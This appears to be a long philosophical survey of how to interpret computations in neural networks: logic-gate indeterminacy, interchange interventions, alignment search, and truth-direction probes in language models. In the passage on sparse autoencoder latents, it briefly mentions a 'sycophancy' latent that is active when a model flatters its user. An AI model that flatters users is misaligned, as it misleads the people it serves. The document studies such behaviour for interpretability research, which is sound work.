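In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Shagrir (2001) used a harder case, in which "true" always means the higher voltages. His gate works between 0 and 10 volts. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, below 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. If "true" means more than 5 volts, the gate computes AND. If it means more than 2.5 volts, the gate computes OR.

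From this, Shagrir argued that what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. A physical system can have several logical structures, but a theory of vision, for example, uses only the one that underlies the visual task. The system's physical make-up can't determine which structure that is, because it supports all of them. The mechanism of the sensors can't either, because replacing them with different sensors that deliver the same information wouldn't change the computation. Shagrir concluded by elimination that the content of the states determines which structure is relevant.

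On this view, the only aspect of content that matters is which objects a neuron's responses group together. Suppose a neuron responds at 0–5 millivolts to green objects and at 5–10 millivolts to red ones. The right cut-off is then 5 millivolts, and it would be the same if the two groups were round and rectangular objects instead.

Shagrir's case is closer to trained networks than the label swap is, because a sigmoid or ReLU unit has a graded output. Anyone who reads such a unit as a gate has to choose a cut-off, and different cut-offs can give different gates.

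### Replies that do without content

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, agrees that a gate's logical function is indeterminate until someone assigns content to its voltages, but denies that its computation is indeterminate. The gate in the table differs from its mirror image, whose output is high if either input is high. Each could serve as an AND gate in a suitable machine, but nobody would confuse them inside the same machine. A table of voltages is therefore enough to identify the computation. On this view, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one do not compute the same thing. Dewhurst admits that the argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation.

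In his history of McCulloch and Pitts, Piccinini found no argument for treating pulses as propositions. He regards relabelling as something observers do that has no effect on how a system works. He takes Shagrir's problem of grouping voltages more seriously. He answers that systems usually use every distinction they can make, so the right description of Shagrir's gate has three values, not two. He also allows a system's connections to its sensors and effectors to help determine which description is right.

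In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) object that these connections may not be enough. If a gate like Shagrir's drives a robot arm, the voltages and the arm's movements are the same whether or not we count a medium movement as moving. They propose that the deciding fact is the function the movement serves in the wider environment.

In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects one gate to a robot arm in two ways. The gate's output is low only if both inputs are low. In one arrangement, pressing a sensor produces a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the other, pressing a sensor produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both sensors are pressed. It seems natural to explain the first arm by OR and the second by AND, and Shagrir holds that what the voltages represent accounts for the difference.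 Frances Egan disagrees in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*. She argues that how the gate responds to each voltage is a fact about its causal organisation, that the relevant outside facts are also causal, and that once those are specified, there is nothing left to settle by appeal to content.

Both sides accept that facts outside the gate matter, and for neural networks this matters more than whether those facts involve content. The people who build a network decide what its inputs and outputs stand for, but nobody assigns labels to its hidden units. The small XOR network can be described as AND(NAND, OR) or, if the labels 0 and 1 are swapped on each hidden unit, as NOR(AND, NOR). These descriptions agree on every input and every change to a hidden unit, so they differ only in wording. This fits Curtis-Trudel's view that a system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling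 scheme.

Moving a cut-off, by contrast, can change a reading's predictions about an intervention, so an experiment may be able to distinguish between the alternatives.

### Swapping part of one run into another

An interchange intervention runs a network on two inputs, called the base and the source. The experimenter copies part of the network's state from the source run into the base run and lets the base run finish. If the copied part holds a variable of a proposed algorithm, the network's output should match the algorithm's output on the base input with that variable set to its source value. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions in which the network's and algorithm's outputs match.

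Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a network that computes AND. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are on and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the answers are always right.

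The hidden units h₁ and h₂ do not store whether the first and second inputs, respectively, are on. If they did, then with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying h₁ from the source would make the output "true". The copy actually gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output is "false".

The guess fails because the hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back, swapping the first coordinate and then reapplying the 20-degree rotation gives the predicted answer every time. Both variables are present, but each lies along a direction that involves both units.

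Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training.

1. The experimenter proposes an algorithm and chooses how many dimensions each of its variables may occupy.
2. The method rotates the activations for a base and a source, swaps the coordinates assigned to one variable, rotates back and runs the rest of the network.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the outputs match the algorithm's more often. The network's own weights stay fixed.
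4. The experimenter measures the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that coordinates belonging to no variable hold the activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour. The method combines the two readings by looking for the variables of a logical rule along directions in activation space.

Geiger and colleagues obtained perfect accuracy on two tasks, but the subspaces they found held different kinds of information. One network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both unmatched. It had a subspace for "the first pair matches" that they could not break down into representations of the individual objects. The other network judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. Its subspace contained representations of the two differing words, from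 which later layers could work out the relation, although it had first seemed to hold a variable for facts such as "dog" entailing "mammal". Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a subspace holds a truth value or the information needed to calculate one.

### Two true-or-false variables in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked the model to say "yes" only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. They also extended the method to learn how many dimensions each variable needs. The rotation was a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and they tried it in seven of the model's 32 layers.

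All four algorithms compared solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not distinguish them. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

| Variables in the algorithm | Best accuracy under swaps | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 85% or more | about 50% |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 85% or more | about 50% |
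| The midpoint of the range | about 72% | about 60% |
| The range as a single item | about 72% | about 60% |

Accuracy under swaps can exceed the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. The algorithms with true-or-false variables fit the results better. The more detailed of these is an AND gate whose two conditions are comparisons of numbers.

The swaps can rule out some other explanations. Suppose the base question is whether 3.50 is between 1.30 and 8.55, and the source question is whether 4.00 is between 5.00 and 9.00. The source amount is below its lower limit, so copying the truth value should change the base answer to "no". If the subspace held only the amount, the model would compare 4.00 with the base limits and still output "yes". But a subspace that held both the amount and the lower limit would also produce "no". As in the entailment task, a high score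 could mean that the subspace stores either the truth value or the numbers that determine it.

The study also found that two of the four candidate algorithms passed. They are compatible, because one leaves out a variable that the other includes. But the experimenters chose the candidates by hand, and readers can't tell from a high score how many untested algorithms would have passed too.

### Tens of thousands of readings for one XOR network

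In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative readings of networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example, which they searched in two ways, computed XOR perfectly and had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output.

The circuit-first search removed units and connections in every possible combination and ran what was left as a separate network. If that network still computed XOR, it counted as a perfect circuit. The search then tried to interpret each circuit as logic gates, working forward from the inputs. For each unit, it listed every cut-off that splits the unit's activations into 0s and 1s, and recorded the resulting gate. If a unit allowed several gates, the search followed each possibility through the later layers. It fixed which side of a cut-off counts as 1, so merely swapping 0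 and 1 in hidden units doesn't inflate the number of interpretations. That number is an underestimate because the search ignored gates spread over several units.

The algorithm-first search started from formulas for XOR and tested which groups of units could hold each formula's intermediate results. A mapping qualified only if every interchange intervention gave the predicted output. The search excluded any mapping contained in a larger one to avoid counting the same mapping repeatedly.

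The example had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 gate readings each, or 45,543 in total. Testing just two formulas by the other method produced 159 perfect mappings, including at least one for each formula.

The totals grew quickly with network size. The medians below are for trained networks with two or five units in each hidden layer and exclude networks with no valid explanation.

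| Units per hidden layer | Circuit-first readings | Algorithm-first mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

To keep the circuit-first search manageable, Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so the true counts are higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations. With three units per hidden layer, both counts fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but not between four and six, plausibly because a network with more to compute has fewer spare units that could form alternatives. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the number of circuits, but the average number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. The noise made no significant difference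 to the mappings.

Larger networks are too big to search completely. In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, a search of only the last few layers, which have three units each, found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Where the extra readings come from

A second XOR network of the same size shows how one circuit can have so many readings. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one of its circuits. The circuit's two units in the first hidden layer are most active when neither input is on, less active when one is, and least active when both are.

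| Unit | Gate with the lower cut-off | Gate with the higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| First | NAND (cut at −0.003) | NOR (cut at 0.321) |
| Second | NAND (cut at 0.230) | NOR (cut at 0.693) |

These are trained versions of Shagrir's gate. In half of the 24 readings, the first unit is NAND and the second is NOR, and in the other half they are reversed. Yet both units have the same simple directional description: their activation falls as more inputs turn on.

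A single swap could rule out at least half of these readings. The swap copies the first unit's activation from a run on the source input, (0, 1), into a run on the base input, (1, 1). If that unit is NAND, it changes from false to true while the second unit, NOR, remains false. That is the normal state for an input with one bit on, so the output should become "true". If the first unit is NOR, it was false in both runs, so the output should stay "false". The network can produce only one of these outputs, but the circuit-first search keeps both readings because it checks only that the gates fit the activations on ordinary inputs.

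Other readings differ only on a combination of unit values that ordinary inputs never produce. For example, the output gate can be read as computing "not A" or "B and not A", where A and B are units in the second hidden layer. These readings give different outputs only when A and B are both off, so an experimenter could tell them apart by forcing both units off.

Interchange interventions leave far fewer possible readings. The same network had 114,230 circuit-first readings, but only 12 mappings for four of the 56 XOR formulas included in the algorithm-first search. The comparison isn't exact, because the second search allowed a narrower range of formulas. Some of the 12 mappings also differ only in which activations count as true. For example, one formula uses NAND and OR, and another uses AND and NOR in the same units. These label swaps are harmless, but they increase the number of mappings.

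### Non-linear mappings that fit almost anything

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and reflections of the activations. The general theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complex system, has no such restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if any reversible function of the activations is allowed.

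They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any network that solves a task can then be matched perfectly with any algorithm that solves it. The number of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also have enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

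The proof works because a flexible mapping can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct activation, so the mapping can identify the input and assign it whatever values the algorithm requires. After a swap, the reverse mapping can supply an activation that leads to the right output. All the logic can therefore be in the mapping rather than the network.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one true-or-false variable for the order of the names. With a non-linear mapping, they reached 100% accuracy under swaps even in models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which had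 never learned the task.

Linear mappings, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy in the largest model only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. When the task was to compare two pairs of objects, linear mappings did much worse in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, while non-linear mappings did almost equally well in every layer. The apparent location of a variable therefore depended on the kind of mapping.

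The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, and some alignments failed. For an algorithm that stores a copy of the first object, all the mappings stayed at around 50%. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the non-linear mapping was too small to use it.

### What a linear mapping assumes

Restricting the mapping to rotations prevents it from computing the algorithm itself, but it also assumes part of the directional reading, because each variable must occupy its own flat subspace at right angles to the others. If a network stores a variable differently, as small recurrent networks do when they store tokens by magnitude, the search can fail even though the network uses that variable. The success of the linear search in Alpaca is evidence that suitable subspaces exist there, but failure for another algorithm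 could mean only that the network stores that algorithm's variables in another form.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This gives some support for the restriction to linear maps, though researchers who search mainly with linear tools are unlikely to find exceptions. In neuroscience, researchers disagree about whether arbitrary linear mappings are too permissive or needlessly restrictive. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists nearly 40 papers that assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods, and only two that test it statistically.

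Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see the close match between linear accuracy and model performance as evidence for linear representations, but could not justify this formally. They also found that linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even a rotation may itself contribute to the score.

### Is a useful reading enough?

One reply to these alternatives is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, and is good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. Defenders of distributed alignment search have used this argument against critics who worry that swaps can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use.

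The reply is right about readings that differ only in their labels. It is less convincing when two readings predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, as the NAND and NOR readings do. Someone who relied on the wrong reading would change the unit and get the opposite of the answer they expected.

Usefulness can also be a demanding standard. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names. On new sentences with familiar names, the same kind of mapping had scored 100%, even with an untrained model. A mapping that works only for familiar names is of little use for prediction. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore show that a mapping is only a lookup table, provided the inputs are new in a relevant way.

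### Does simplicity pick one out?

Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. In the circuit with 24 readings, all the readings use the same units and connections, so circuit size cannot distinguish them. Formula length distinguishes some pairs, since "not A" is shorter than "B and not A". But the two ways of assigning NAND and NOR to the first-layer units can use the same formula with the gates exchanged, so neither is simpler.

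Simplicity is more promising as a limit on mappings. A rotation is simpler than a deep non-linear network, and in the experiments simpler mappings needed a better-trained model to succeed. But it is unclear how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Researchers never agreed on an answer to the same question about probes, which arose because a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. The compact proofs for group-operation networks offer one possible standard, because they measure how much accuracy an explanation can guarantee and how much computation the proof takes. So far they have worked only for small networks.

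### Stricter causal tests

The remaining reply is to make the causal tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues point out that the full theory of causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for all of a network's states, and that researchers should have causal grounds for leaving a component out. Ordinary interchange tests can omit units that the proposed mapping doesn't use. A stricter test would check that changing those units makes no difference, which could rule out many of the alternative circuits.

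Stricter tests are not enough if the mapping is unrestricted. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues guarantees a mapping that gives perfect results on every swap whose values come from real inputs, including swaps built from earlier swaps. It doesn't cover interventions that set activations to values that no input or combination of swaps could produce. Such interventions might separate more readings, but they put the network into states it never enters in use, so its response may be little evidence of how it normally works. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* observes that the dispute over linear mappings is tied to which operations on a network should count as evidence.

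## What proposition, if any, a learned direction expresses, 2023–2026

Even if causal tests showed which variable a direction holds, they would not show whether the direction has propositional content. The best-known example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that was active for both texts about the bridge and pictures of it. When they amplified the latent, the model brought up the bridge again and again.

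The direction might carry any of four things.

| What it might carry | When it would be in error | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept of the bridge | Never, because a concept alone makes no claim | It is equally active for "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open" |
| The claim that the bridge is present | When it is active and there is no such bridge | The model answers other questions as if the bridge were there |
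| A disposition to talk about the bridge | Never | Amplifying it changes the topic whatever the question |
| The goal of talking about the bridge | Never, though the goal may go unmet | The model finds new ways to raise the topic when the old ones fail |

Amplifying the latent could produce talk of the bridge in all four cases, so that result can't be used to tell them apart. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that other bridges can activate the latent too. Such an activation would be an error if the content is "the Golden Gate Bridge is here", but not if it is "a bridge is here". Another latent, labelled "sycophancy", is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this latent may mark a trait of the model without representing anything.

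The word "feature" is part of the trouble. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers use it both for a vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, and for the content the vehicle carries. The bridge experiments identify a vehicle, and the label "bridge" suggests a content without specifying which of the four it is.

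### Why a list of features is not a proposition

Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough to understand a system. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Adding a feature for "not" helps with this pair, but not in general. "Water the roses, not the ferns" and "Water the ferns, not the roses" contain the same concepts, including the negation, but give opposite instructions.

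Even a complete proposition would not specify the system's attitude towards it. A system might represent that a war has started because it believes this, wants it, or is working through a hypothetical case. Philosophers call belief, desire and supposition propositional attitudes, since each is a stance towards a proposition. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

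Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes from dispositional ones. An occurrent attitude is currently active, like a judgement someone makes while reading a question, and a network would hold it in its activations. A dispositional attitude persists when inactive, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and a network would hold it in its weights. A direction in activation space can therefore be a vehicle for a current judgement, but a lasting belief has to lie in whatever makes the network produce that judgement when the subject comes up.

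In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to change such a lasting belief by altering a middle layer of a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. The argument over Networks A and B lacked this kind of test, which changes one stored item and checks what else changes. But Chalmers reports that the edit didn't work in reverse. "Rome has a tower called" did not lead to "the Eiffel Tower", whereas someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would complete both sentences accordingly. The edit seems to have changed what follows the tower's name more than it changed a belief about where the tower is.

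### Chalmers on probes and sparse autoencoders

Probes can target whole propositions. Belinda Li and colleagues gave a model text about a miniature world and trained probes to decode facts from it, such as whether the key was in the chest. Probes on the Othello network decode facts about single squares, and interventions show that the network uses them. But a researcher must already know which propositions are true to train a probe, and needs a new probe for each proposition, so this method cannot find a thought nobody anticipated. It also suits belief-like states better than goals, since there is no obvious way to label training examples for goals.

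Sparse autoencoders avoid the first two problems because they find directions without labels. Chalmers considers them the more promising basis for an open-ended log, but the log would mostly record concepts. A few latents may stand for propositions, such as one that is active when a piece of code is unsafe, but there are too many propositions for each to have its own latent. With 1,000 people and 200 countries, 1,200 latents cover the concepts, but covering every proposition of the form "this person lives in that country" would take 200,000. Published work also gives little evidence that latents distinguish believing something from wanting it. The interpretations of the latents are uncertain too, since the researchers relied on Claude itself for many of them.

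### Conditions for representing and for believing

Philosophers have proposed tests for whether a state has content. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and an experiment to test each.

1. **Information.** A probe can predict the property from the activations on new inputs.
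2. **Use.** Making the activation less informative about the property, while preserving what it carries about everything else, makes the system perform its task worse.
3. **Possible error.** The activation can be wrong about an input. If it is, moving it towards the correct value, again with everything else unchanged, improves the system's performance.

The second and third tests need some way to tell how the rest of the network reads the activation. For this, Harding uses all successful probes that could plausibly stand in for the later layers. If the later layers are linear, for example, only linear probes qualify. This rules out the lookup-table mappings that can fit any algorithm to any network, but Harding does not specify exactly which probes are plausible.

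Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating a model's internal state as belief-like, each of which can be met to a degree. Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Coherence requires it to be consistent across logically related and reworded sentences, so that if it represents "A is to the left of B" as true, it also represents "B is to the right of A" as true. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state, as a believer would, when producing text.

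Both sets of conditions can be applied to the single hyperplane of the car's AND unit. The unit takes its inputs from the door and seat-belt sensors, and the engine can start only when the unit fires. Its proposed content is "the car is ready to drive".

| Condition | Does the unit meet it? |
|---|---|
| Information or accuracy | Yes, if the sensors usually work |
| Use | Yes, because erasing the signal would make the engine start or stall at the wrong times |
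| Possible error | Yes, because when the belt sensor sticks at 1, forcing the unit to 0 prevents an unsafe start |
| Coherence | Barely, because the unit has no reading for "the door is closed" or for "the door is closed or the belt is fastened" |
| Uniformity | No, because it covers one subject |

By Harding's conditions, the unit with a stuck belt sensor misrepresents the car, but this verdict depends on the unit's task. Forcing the unit to 0 is an improvement if its task is to keep unbelted drivers off the road, but makes it worse if its task is only to compute AND of two signals, which it has done correctly. The weights are the same in both cases. Harding's test gives a definite answer once someone has fixed the task.

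*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but objects to making representation depend on a task. It also drops the condition that error be possible, arguing that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain why a system fails. Herrmann and Levinstein omit this condition because any state that represents sentences as true or false can assign the wrong value, and so meets it automatically.

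The AND unit represents something by Harding's standard, but it is nothing like a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's, because its hyperplane only divides the states of one car. A hyperplane in a language model that separates true sentences from false ones, whatever their subject, would be a better candidate for belief.

### Looking for a direction of truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a hyperplane in the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter LLaMA-2 models. They wrote sets of simple statements, each with a fixed template: "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]" and "x is larger than y". Other sets contained negations, or pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or".

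To choose which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark ("The Geometry of Truth", 2023) ran a model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, then copied some of its activations into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Activations at the end of the statement affected whether the model went on to label it true, so they trained linear probes on activations from that position.

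Probes trained only on number comparisons, using both "larger" and "smaller", classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy in the two bigger models. The wording of the statements can't explain this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested the same transfer with a classifier trained on the words alone, which scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. The published probes scored 0.97.

Marks and Tegmark then added or subtracted each direction while the model judged Spanish translations. In the table, 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

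| Direction and training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cities | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Difference of means, cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means, cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
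| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The "larger" and "smaller" direction classifies the translations almost perfectly in the 13B model, but pushing along it has a fairly weak effect. A direction can therefore contain the information without being the one that most affects the answer.

The last row shows the opposite problem. That direction came from text that made no factual claims and differed only in whether the final token was probable. Its probes classified truth worse than chance on some of the other datasets, but intervening with the direction still changed many answers. Truth and text probability correlated at 0.95 in the Spanish translations, so it is hard to determine from interventions there which of the two the direction represents. The direction from statements about cities and their negations is better evidence for truth, because probable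 statements are mostly true in the first set and mostly false in the second.

Even this direction might represent something narrower than truth. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that the labels "commonly believed" or "verifiable" would fit these statements as well as "true" does.

### Sentences with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) showed that a probe can classify statements well but fail on their negations. They rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and trained it on the activations of LLaMA 30B. The probe was a small neural network with hidden layers, so its decision boundary didn't have to be a hyperplane. After training on six other subjects, it classified scientific facts with 82.6% accuracy at the model's last layer, but negated facts with only 40.8%. They then added the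 original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training set. Accuracy on negated facts rose to 52.6% at that layer and 60.1% at the best of the three layers they tested.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1 and are far apart, which is a small part of coherence. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving sentences without "not" an average probability of at least 0.97 and their negations at most 0.04. Such a probe meets both of the method's requirements but is right only half the time. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that stricter logical tests would not isolate truth either, since a property such as "most people believe it" could pass many of them.

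Negation raises the XOR problem again. A statement that a city is in a country is true if the two match and the sentence has no "not", or if they don't match and it has one. A truth direction that covers sentences with and without "not" therefore needs more than one direction for "these match" and another for "contains 'not'".

Truth and matching coincide in sentences without "not", so a probe trained only on such sentences may learn a mixture of the two, just as a probe can mix a feature with an XOR. In negated sentences, matching is the opposite of truth, so if matching varies more strongly than truth, the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones.

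Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested probes across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a perfect reversal. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on those statements from layer 4, but scored about 0 on their negations in layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both.

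Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses for negated sentences and how much along one that doesn't. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.1, and at layer 12 both were about 0.33. After that, the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had reported in 2024 that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace made up of these two directions. They had looked only at layer 12, which Poulis and colleagues take to be a stage in the computation.

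Model size matters as well as depth. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that probes trained on "larger" statements and tested on "smaller" ones scored 0.07 in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model. The 13B probe was almost perfectly wrong, as it would be if it had learned "the first number is bigger". These scores are consistent with the proposal in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that failures under negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary of that paper, truth directions carried over well to simple logical transformations but less well to question-answering tests.

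### How far one truth direction reaches

Poulis and colleagues found a clearer limit when checking a statement took several steps. In one task, the statements took the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities, where the model can just check each one, scored 0.57 on the longer lists. Some information about the right answer was therefore available, but along a different direction from the one learned on the shorter lists. In arithmetic, probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

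These failures could have occurred because the model worked out whether the statement is true but stored the result elsewhere, or because it didn't work it out at all. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

The wording of the prompt also changed the direction. For simple facts, the direction in bare statements was almost perpendicular to the one that appeared when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy on prompts that included the question, but only at some layers. Marks and Tegmark's directions came from bare statements and still changed the answers in a prompt that asked for a verdict. The two settings must therefore share something, but a probe trained in one may not work in the other.

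*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind often did poorly on another, but a probe trained jointly on all the study's kinds of truth and lying did well. The paper concludes that there are both general and specialised truth directions, and finds that the specialised ones steer the model more effectively. This is awkward for Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, because different directions best meet the uniformity and use conditions.

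The evidence on use is also narrow. Marks and Tegmark's model was labelling statements as true or false, but a belief should affect other tasks too. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test, in which researchers would push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, it was using that state as a belief.

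Another drawback of a single hyperplane is that it puts every sentence on one side or the other, including those about which the model has no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, replace it with a probe that has more than two classes.

Truth directions in current models meet the accuracy criterion for belief well on simple facts, the coherence criterion only from the middle layers on, and the uniformity criterion in part. They are more like beliefs than the AND unit is, but the evidence doesn't support a single "belief direction" that works for every sentence.

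### Building facts by binding

A truth direction has the same value for "Paris is in France" as for "61 is larger than 54". At most it marks the current statement as true, so the rest of the activations must represent the statement itself. If those activations contain only concepts, the problem of the roses and the ferns arises again.

Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France. The sum of the directions for the two names and the two countries would be the same if the text said that Greg lives in France and Anna lives in Italy. A network can distinguish the two cases by adding a shared tag to the vectors for things that belong together. In a simplified version with one extra coordinate, Greg and Italy both get a tag of 1, and Anna and France both get −1. The product of two tags is then 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other. Testing whether two tags are equal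 is the complement of XOR, so a single threshold unit that receives the two tags can't detect a match, and a probe for binding needs some way to compare them.

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2023 that language models bind concepts roughly by giving their vectors the same values in a "binding subspace". Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt built on this in 2024 to decode whole facts. As Chalmers describes the method, a name probe finds the names in the input, a country probe finds the countries, and a binding probe determines which name goes with which country. A propositional probe then combines the results into a statement such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

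This improves on listing features, and it needs far fewer probes than one per fact. For 1,000 people and 200 countries, the same few probes cover all 200,000 possible facts. Like the tensor-product probe for Othello, it gives the directional reading something like a subject and a predicate.

Finding that a model binds Greg to Italy doesn't reveal how the two are related. "Greg lives in Italy" and "Greg has never lived in Italy" could both produce the same binding. If the texts are only about where people live, the experimenter can supply "lives in", but in ordinary text a further probe would have to identify the relation and any negation. The decoded statement also doesn't show the model's attitude toward it, since a model can track the content of a text without treating it as true.

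Chalmers calls the method suggestive but highly regimented, and thinks researchers could combine binding probes with the concepts that sparse autoencoders find. Williams and colleagues list as an open question how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts.

### Whether propositions are the right terms

Some critics think looking for propositions inside a language model is a mistake. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts which words are likely to follow others, and so "has no notion of truth or falsehood". On this view, saying that a model knows where Burundi is would be like saying that Wikipedia knows. Emily Bender and colleagues had made a similar case in 2021, calling such models "stochastic parrots".

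Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success rather than true beliefs, but tracking the truth helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could also help a system predict words. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen in a one-layer transformer. In the training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it began to separate true from false along a linear boundary, which improved its predictions of later words. This result answers the argument that word prediction rules out any sensitivity to truth, although it doesn't show that the resulting state is a belief.

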